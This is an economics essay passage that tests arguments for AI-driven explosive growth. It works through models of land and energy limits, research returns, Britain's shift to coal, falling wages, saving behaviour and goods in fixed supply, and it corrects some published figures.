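The projection for 2030 may well be too low. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and an estimated 1.4 respectively a year earlier. Running at full power, the additional capacity would use almost 70 TWh a year, nearly three quarters of the average annual increase projected for all the world's data centres. OpenAI alone expects to have at least ten gigawatts in 2027. Unless some of these plans fail, data centres will use far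 more electricity than projected.

Most of this power has to come from one country, since about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. Connecting a new site to the grid can take much longer than building it. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. In the frozen-capital calculation, an average investment delay of five years was enough to keep growth below the explosive threshold. Companies can avoid part of the wait by paying more to put gas turbines or solar panels next to the data centre. Whether they can do so for hundreds of gigawatts depends on how fast turbine and battery factories expand, which investment can change.

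### An economy with one input it can't make

Trammell and Korinek add land to an economy in which machines can do all work. Let X be the combined amount of machines and workers, W the fixed amount of land, and θ the share of output that goes to landowners. Output is then

$$Y=A\,X^{1-\theta}\,W^{\theta}.$$

Because W never changes, output grows at the growth rate of technology plus 1 − θ times the growth rate of X. In the long run, X grows as fast as output, since people build it out of output. Writing g for that common rate and g_A for the growth of technology gives g = g_A + (1 − θ)g, and so

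$$g=\frac{g_A}{\theta}.$$

In this model, an automated economy grows 20 times as fast as technology if land's share of output is 5%. Today only capital can be accumulated, and its share of output is about a third, so the economy grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. Automation therefore raises long-run growth about 13-fold, even though land remains scarce. If technology grows by 1.4% a year, as it has in rich countries, long-run growth is 28% a year.

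The predicted growth rate is very sensitive to θ, the land share. A share of 2% gives growth of 70% a year, 10% gives 14%, and 20% gives 7%. Growth stays explosive, at 30% a year or more, only if the share is below 4.7%. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of output and that their share isn't rising appreciably. Nobody knows the land share accurately enough to use this model to predict growth of 30% a year.

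Growth also takes decades to approach its long-run rate. Suppose the economy saves 20% of output and replaces its chips every three years, so that growth starts at about 10% a year. In the model, growth eventually rises to 28%, but it is only about 15% after 20 years. Over the first few decades, saving and the cost of a digital worker matter much more than land.

Land hardly affects the transition either. The frozen-capital calculation already held fixed everything that earns the 30% of output not paid to labour, including land, so making land scarce changes nothing during the 5.5 years of explosive growth. Land matters afterwards, when people start building ordinary capital again. The power-law formula for frozen capital then applies with an exponent of 0.95 instead of 0.7. Growth starts at about 0.29 and, without better technology, is still 0.25 ten years later. If technology improves by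 1.4% a year, growth hardly falls. Under the formula, explosive growth can last at most 63 years, compared with 7.8 years when all capital is frozen.

This depends on land being as easy to replace as the Cobb-Douglas form assumes. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5, a land share of 5% limits output to 20 times its initial level. A build-up of workers and machines that would have raised output 20-fold without the land limit raises it only about tenfold. Land's share of output rises as output grows, so a small share today is weak evidence that land will stay unimportant in an economy ten times as large. Even with this limit, growth could exceed 30% for several years.

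### The 0.68 threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu's research argument needs growth to accelerate, and fixed factors can prevent that. With their figure of 0.32 for the returns to research, doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Suppose that doubling everything people can build multiplies output by 2^d when technology stays the same. If some of the doubled inputs also do research, output is eventually multiplied by 2^(d+0.32). When d is above 0.68, output more than doubles, which allows a larger expansion next time, and growth accelerates. Below that, each round of investment yields less than the one before.

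Under Cobb-Douglas, fixed factors' share of output could reach 32% before the acceleration stopped, and land's share is at most about 5%. Even if nobody could build ordinary capital, digital workers alone would give a d of 0.7, just above the threshold. But this holds only while labour's share stays at 70%. With a σ of 0.5, labour's share falls so quickly that acceleration through research would end almost immediately.

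The threshold might be lower for AI. Trammell and Korinek describe work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as more of the population has gone into research. Without that decline, they estimate the returns to research at about 0.6, not 0.32. Companies that copy their best AI researcher would avoid the decline, so the threshold would be about 0.4.

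Erdil and Besiroglu think actual returns to scale are well above 0.68. The studies they cite measure returns in firms and industries. A firm can buy more land as it grows, but the world as a whole can't, so the estimates are better evidence that large factories work as well as small ones than that an economy can double in size on the same land.

The digital-worker argument doesn't depend on the threshold, because it requires only that the first years of investment be large compared with the existing workforce, not that growth accelerate. If d is only 0.5, lasting acceleration is far out of reach. But with $15,000 workers that never wear out and a saving rate of 20%, growth still starts at 0.74 a year and stays above 0.3 for two years, during which output rises about 2.5-fold. So fixed factors can defeat the research argument and still allow a short period of explosive growth, which is what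 Erdil and Besiroglu claim.

### How much land and energy is left

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now. They compare 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight hitting the Earth with a "global yearly energy consumption" of about 4 × 10^13 watts. The second figure is in watts, so it must be an average rate rather than a yearly amount. It is about twice the actual rate, because the world uses about 180,000 TWh of energy a year, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Their figure for sunlight is too low. An average of about 340 watts reaches each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, which comes to 1.7 × 10^17 watts over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres of surface.

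With both corrections, people use about 0.012% of incoming sunlight, not 0.09%. Later in the same paper, Erdil and Besiroglu put the share at about 0.01%. Trammell and Korinek's figure, less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the ground, is also consistent with this, because only about half of incoming sunlight gets through the atmosphere. The corrections strengthen the argument, since energy use could in theory grow several thousand-fold.

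In practice, people could use only a small part of that. If energy use rose a hundredfold and the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power avoids most of this problem because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but it needs land.

Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They call this two orders of magnitude of room, though it is a factor of about 67. Much of the rest grows food, so people could not build on all of it. However, they also assume that land use has to rise in proportion to output, which may overstate the land needed because people can build upwards.

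They conclude that a hundredfold rise in output would still allow explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so the transition could take no more than about 17.5 years. If output rose 67-fold, the limit would be 16 years, still much longer than the five and a half years of explosive growth in the frozen-capital case.

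Another check is how much land digital workers would need. At OpenAI's power use, a brain-equivalent draws about 1.4 kilowatts. A large solar farm yields roughly ten watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so each worker would need about 140 square metres of solar farm.

- A digital workforce as large as today's human one would need about 500,000 square kilometres of solar farms, an area the size of Spain. It would draw about five terawatts, more than all the electricity the world now generates.
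- The 11 billion workers at the end of the American frozen-capital calculation would need about as much land as all the world's towns and cities now cover.
- The 440 billion workers in the most extreme version of that calculation would need more than 60% of all habitable land.

Land would therefore not stop a transition to a few billion digital workers, but it rules out the most extreme growth figures unless chips become much more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, as far as physical limits go, the Earth could support 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 virtual workers. On today's chips, those workers would need about 800 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. The estimate is good evidence that the laws of physics won't be the first thing to stop growth, but it is little help in predicting what industry could build in the next 20 years.

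### How Britain came to need less land

An economy can escape the limits of a fixed factor, as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate England's productivity from 1250 to 1870 in *When Did Growth Begin?* They find no productivity growth before 1600 and about 2% per decade from then until 1800.

Their method relies on the Black Death of 1348, which left England with far fewer workers for the same amount of land. Wages rose, then fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The size of these changes shows how much each worker's output depended on land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54%, ten times as much as a 5% land share would imply today. Capital and labour each had an exponent of about 0.23, so doubling the workforce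 alone would have raised output by only 17%.

The estimates from 1760 on also use data on land rents. England's population and capital stock grew enormously, which should have made land very expensive, but rents rose only modestly. The best explanation is that producers had come to need less land. By 1860, land's exponent had fallen to 0.29, while those of capital and labour had risen to about 0.35 and 0.36.

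Before steam engines, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which need land for food or trees. Coal supplied most of the growth in energy use in England and Wales, which rose from 65 petajoules in 1560, 11% of it from coal, to 1,835 petajoules in 1850, 92% of it from coal. Between 1700 and 1850, energy from all other sources rose by only 72%.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that if land stayed as important as before, productivity must have grown by 16% per decade in the early nineteenth century to explain the rise in wages. If land became less important, productivity need only have grown by 5% per decade. Much of the growth that looked like general improvement in technology came from removing one bottleneck, the dependence on land.

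Before 1760, when the economy depended heavily on land, labour and capital together had a d of 0.46, so even an unlimited supply of copied workers and machines would have quickly run into the land limit. By 1860 their d was 0.71, slightly above the 0.68 threshold, which was estimated from modern American data. The digital-worker argument is plausible partly because the economy now depends much less on land.

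The British case is an encouraging precedent for AI in that coal halved the importance of land, but this took a century, and output never grew at anything like 30% a year during that time. An economy doubling every 2.3 years would have to find substitutes much faster. Solar farms would also make energy depend partly on land again, although a hectare of panels yields at least ten times as much energy as a hectare of forest.

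## Who pays for AI workers and who gets the output

The growth rates so far are based on the assumptions that people save a fixed share of output, usually 20%, and always want more output, however much they have. AI workers would make both assumptions less plausible, because they would change who earns the economy's income and how much each person can consume.

### From 1% of output to 14%

At the growth-maximising split, 70% of investment goes into digital workers, or 14% of output at a 20% saving rate. World spending on AI chips and data centres is only now approaching 1% of output. Trammell and Korinek note that US spending on information-processing equipment of every kind was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2% of a $29 trillion economy. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites an estimate of about $286 billion for private US investment in AI in 2025,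 or roughly 1% of output.

Spending on digital workers would therefore have to rise about 14-fold relative to output. In the frozen-capital calculation the rise would have to be 20-fold, because people put all their savings into digital workers. Most of today's savings only replace worn-out buildings and machines. If people kept replacing them and paid for digital workers by consuming less, consumption would have to fall by about a sixth.

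A cut in consumption that large is hard to imagine in a single year, but growth would make it unnecessary. Once output had doubled, people could consume as much as they do today and still save 60% of output. The first investors also wouldn't have to wait for others to save more. A $15,000 digital worker that adds $78,000 a year to output earns enough to buy five more within a year, if its owner reinvests everything and manufacturers can supply the chips. So finance is scarcest at the start, and after that the outcome depends on what the owners of digital workers do with their income.

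### What happens to wages

While ordinary capital is frozen, there is a simple link between growth and wages. Let w be the wage of an average worker, which equals what one more worker adds to output. Each year's savings, sY, buy sY/c digital workers, and each of them adds w. Dividing by output gives the growth rate:

$$g=\frac{s\,w}{c}.$$

With a wage of $78,000, a saving rate of 20% and a build cost of $15,000, growth starts at 104% a year, as before. It falls to 30% when the wage has fallen 71%, to $22,500. The formula doesn't contain the elasticity of substitution σ, so the wage has to fall by the same amount however easily labour replaces capital. The elasticity only affects how long this takes, which is 5.5 years if σ is 1 and 14 months if σ is 0.5. Human workers would then receive about 1% of output if σ is 1 and 10% if σ is 0.5, compared with 70% at the start.

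Wages would not necessarily recover as people built more factories, the way they do after a wave of immigration. Investors would order more digital workers whenever that paid better than buying equipment, so in the Cobb-Douglas case equipment per worker would settle at about $6,400 and never return to $389,000. From then on, no firm would pay a person much more than the cost of financing a digital replacement.

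In Trammell and Korinek's version of this economy, human wages rise only if general technology improves faster than capital's share times the rate at which artificial workers get cheaper. If technology improved by 1.4% a year and digital workers got cheaper as fast as AI chips did from 2023 to 2025, wages would fall by about 10% a year.

These results apply to AI workers that can replace a person completely. If people remain even slightly different from machines, a growing stock of machines makes their work more valuable. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can then rise rapidly along with output, although a scarce factor such as land can cancel much of the gain. Yango assumes that AI replaces people in some tasks but helps labour as a whole, and finds that better AI raises wages unless it substitutes for labour much more easily than most estimates suggest. This assumption fits AI tools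 reasonably well, but digital workers are substitutes by definition. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, find in their main model that wages fall at first and later rise, but the rise can easily take generations to arrive.

### If the owners of capital do the saving

Falling wages shift income to the owners of digital workers, and the effect on growth depends on how much these owners save. Berg and colleagues assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. They conclude that automation is good for growth and bad for equality, and this result holds across quite different models of the labour market. The assumption has some empirical support, since people who live mostly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than those who live mostly on capital.

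Suppose people save 8% of wages and 48% of capital income. These numbers are invented, but they produce today's overall saving rate of 20% if wages are 70% of income. Once there are as many digital workers as human ones, human wages are only 35% of income in the Cobb-Douglas case, and the overall saving rate rises to 34% without anyone changing their habits. It approaches 48% as digital workers come to far outnumber human ones.

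One of the weakest parts of the digital-worker argument is that lasting explosive growth requires a saving rate of 35% if digital workers cost $15,000 and both chips and other capital wear out. A saving rate of 48% would meet that requirement and give growth of about 49% a year. If σ is 0.5, though, saving 48% gives growth of only 27% a year, even if nothing wears out.

### If the young do the saving

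Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming different savers. In their model everyone lives for two periods. The young work and save a fixed part of their wages, and the old live on their savings and leave no inheritance. All new capital therefore comes out of wages. Savers can invest either in machines that people operate or in robots that need no operator.

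Suppose capital's share is a third in ordinary firms, the young earn 100 and save 50, and every dollar saved returns two dollars a generation later. The old then receive 100, and total output is 200. If robots become twice as productive, savers move money from machines into robots until both return four dollars per dollar saved. This leaves workers with less equipment and cuts their wage to 71.

- In the first generation, the old still have the 50 they saved earlier, which now returns 200. Output rises to 271.
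- The young have earned only 71, so they save 35. A generation later those savings return 141, and output falls back to 212.

Making robots twice as good raises output by 6% in the long run. People who are already old when the better robots arrive get a windfall. Everyone born later earns less when young but gets a higher return on savings and, with these numbers, ends up exactly as well off as before. If capital's share were any higher, or people were less patient, later generations would be worse off.

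*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents an older version of the idea, in which people also invest in their own skills. In its numerical example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The wage of young, unskilled workers falls from 5.10 to 2.53, so they can afford less training and fewer machines. Every generation loses except the one that is already old, although total output ends up higher than before.

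*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, warns that smart machines can undermine their own customer base, so that more supply leads over time to less demand. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it, so goods need not pile up unsold. In the paper's two-generation example, the damage comes from the owners spending everything, which leaves less capital for the next generation.

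This may matter little for a claim about growth "for some time", because the harm in these models takes a generation to arrive and the transition might last a few years. A harsher test starts the harm immediately by assuming that people save only out of human wages, that the owners of digital workers consume all their income from the first day, and that ordinary capital stays fixed. With $15,000 workers that don't wear out, growth still starts at 104% a year, but it stays above 30% for only 1.3 years instead of 5.5, and output roughly doubles instead of rising 18-fold. If σ is 0.5, explosive growth lasts about eight months. So explosive growth is still possible under this objection, but only for a short time.

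Actual behaviour is probably closer to what Berg and colleagues assume, at least at first. The largest buyers of AI chips are a few very profitable companies, whose managers decide how much to reinvest, and their main shareholders are not pensioners running down their savings. In the longer run, it matters a lot whether wealthy people pass their wealth on or spend it. Yango finds that when people live longer, they save more for retirement, which lowers the return on capital, while better AI raises it. The share of Americans aged 65 and over should rise from 17% in 2022 to about 23% in 2050, which is too slow for ageing to make much difference during the transition.

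Redistribution would have opposite effects on growth in the two cases. In the two-generation example, the government could take 29 from the old each generation, about a fifth of their profit on savings, and give it to the young. The young would again have 100 and save 50, output would stay at 271, and every generation would gain. But if workers save 8% of their income and owners save 48%, moving 10% of output from owners to workers lowers the economy's saving rate by four percentage points. Benzell and colleagues add that such policies must be closely tailored by skill and generation, and that blunt policies, such as forcing companies to open their technology to everyone, can make matters worse.

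### Saving when returns are enormous

A fixed saving rate is an odd assumption when an investment can return 150% a year. People might save more because each dollar saved buys so much future consumption, or less because they will soon be rich anyway and would prefer to enjoy some of that wealth now. Erdil and Besiroglu mention both possibilities but don't work out which is stronger.

Economists compare the two with a number, η, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar. If η is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. A person who plans ahead sensibly will arrange for consumption to grow at the rate

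$$\frac{r-i}{\eta},$$

where r is the return on saving and i is impatience, perhaps 2% a year. When digital workers cost $15,000, the best mix of workers and equipment returns 151% a year before wear, so consumption grows by about 75% a year if η is 2 and by 37% if it is 4. Explosive growth is what investors would choose as long as η is below about 5, or about 4 if a third of the chips wear out every year. Models of growth commonly use values between 1 and 3, so in the Cobb-Douglas case the 20% saving rate looks too low, if anything. If σ is 0.5, the return is only 56%, and η has to be below 1.8, or about 1.6 if a third of the chips wear out every year. Saving is then a much more doubtful support for the argument.

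Interest rates would be very high in either case. With η at 2, people will accept consumption growth of 30% a year only if they earn about 62% on their savings, and borrowers would have to pay the same rate. The owners of a power station that takes five years to build would have to repay about 22 dollars for each dollar spent on the first day. Lenders would finance projects that pay off within months and neglect slower ones, which would make any shortage of power lines or generators last longer. A steep rise in long-term interest rates would be an early sign that investors expected explosive growth.

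Trammell and Korinek use the same reasoning for an economy in which machines do all the work and also keep getting better. Suppose that the return starts at a and rises at a constant rate g_a. A dollar invested at the start then grows by year t to

$$R_t=\exp\!\left[\frac{a}{g_a}\left(e^{g_a t}-1\right)\right].$$

The exponent grows exponentially, so wealth grows at an ever faster rate. An investor's consumption rises in proportion to R_t raised to the power 1/η, apart from a small correction for impatience. This power only divides the exponent by η, so consumption growth also accelerates. If a is 1.5, g_a is 2% a year and η is 2, consumption grows by 74% a year at first and by about 150% a year after 35 years. Investors couldn't finance that growth while saving almost nothing, so saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

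The argument fails if η rises without limit as people get richer, at least as fast as the return. People would then care so little about further consumption that they would not wait for it at any interest rate. The argument also requires technology to keep improving. With fixed technology, as in the digital-worker calculation, the growth rate is constant, and whether it is explosive depends on η.

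Trammell and Korinek's argument also requires the same investor, or the same family, to be planning throughout. In the two-generation model, people also spread their consumption sensibly over their lives, with an η of 1, but each new generation starts with only its wages, which robots lower. As robots improve, output in the example eventually rises only with the square root of their productivity. The argument therefore addresses the worry that rich investors will lose interest in saving, but not the worry that capital will belong to people who spend it all before they die.

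### The same number of customers

When a population doubles, output can double without anyone becoming richer, because the newcomers can live as everyone else did, in more houses of the same kind. Economists call this growth on the extensive margin. Digital workers don't eat or rent flats, so if their own consumption doesn't count as output, all the extra output has to go to the existing population, which is growth on the intensive margin. Historically, output per person has risen largely because of better products and methods, which the digital-worker model leaves out.

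American output in 2019 was about $61,000 per person, and the 18-fold rise in the frozen-capital calculation would bring it to about $1.1 million. In a production function, this is equivalent to 18 times as many Americans each having $61,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people already know how to use much higher incomes. They write that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude and, if resources were available, would need no new technology. They also argue that higher consumption per person makes resources no scarcer than a larger population does.

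How far this goes depends on whom one counts as the richest. According to figures that Sachs and Kotlikoff cited in 2012, the top tenth of American households received half of all income, five times the average, and the top 1% received about a quarter, or 25 times the average. At a growth rate of 0.3, bringing everyone up to the top tenth would take about five and a half years, and bringing everyone up to the top 1% almost 11. "Orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration unless the benchmark is the top 1% or higher, but either benchmark leaves room for the few years of explosive growth that the claim requires. The world as a whole has more room. Raising its average output per person to the American level would require roughly a sixfold increase at market exchange rates, almost entirely in goods that already exist, such as solid houses, clinics and refrigerators.

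But people can only buy those goods if they have an income. If the richest tenth of Americans owned all the digital workers and equipment at the end of the 5.5-year path, they would receive nearly all the output, about $11 million each per year, while everyone else would live on wages that had fallen by 71%. The reply works best if ownership is broad or governments redistribute. Otherwise, most of the extra output has to be luxuries for a few people or more digital workers.

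### Goods that nobody can copy

Rich people spend much of their money on other people's time, hiring cooks, private tutors and lawyers who answer the phone at night. Digital workers and robots could provide many of these services to everyone, except those that people want only from a human. But rich people also pay for things that exist in limited numbers. More workers can't create more houses on a particular stretch of coast, or more places among the best 1% of anything. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of these things rises and the same number of people get them.

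Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for goods that only humans can provide also applies to goods in fixed supply, such as location and status. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on such goods, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.5. A tenfold rise in everything else then raises measured output only 5.3-fold, and people end up spending more than half their income on the fixed goods. Output can never rise more than tenfold, however much everything else grows. If the elasticity is 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider more realistic for human preferences, the same expansion raises output sevenfold, and the ceiling is above 200-fold.

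Fixed goods would therefore slow measured growth a lot within a decade, but probably not prevent a few years of explosive growth. The 10% is a guess, and it could easily be too low for people with very high incomes. Some scarcity is also less permanent than it looks. Much of the value of a big-city flat comes from being near well-paid jobs, and that part would shrink if AI did those jobs. People also invent new ways to compete for status when the old ones become common.

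Such goods would not stop investors from saving either. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, η approaches 2 as everything else becomes abundant, rather than rising without limit. Investors would still want to build more, so the number of chips, robots and power stations could keep growing rapidly while measured output levelled off. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured output. They add that humans might not remain the only customers. If AI systems could own property and decide what to buy, their purchases would also count towards world output, and they might not want goods such as a view of the sea.
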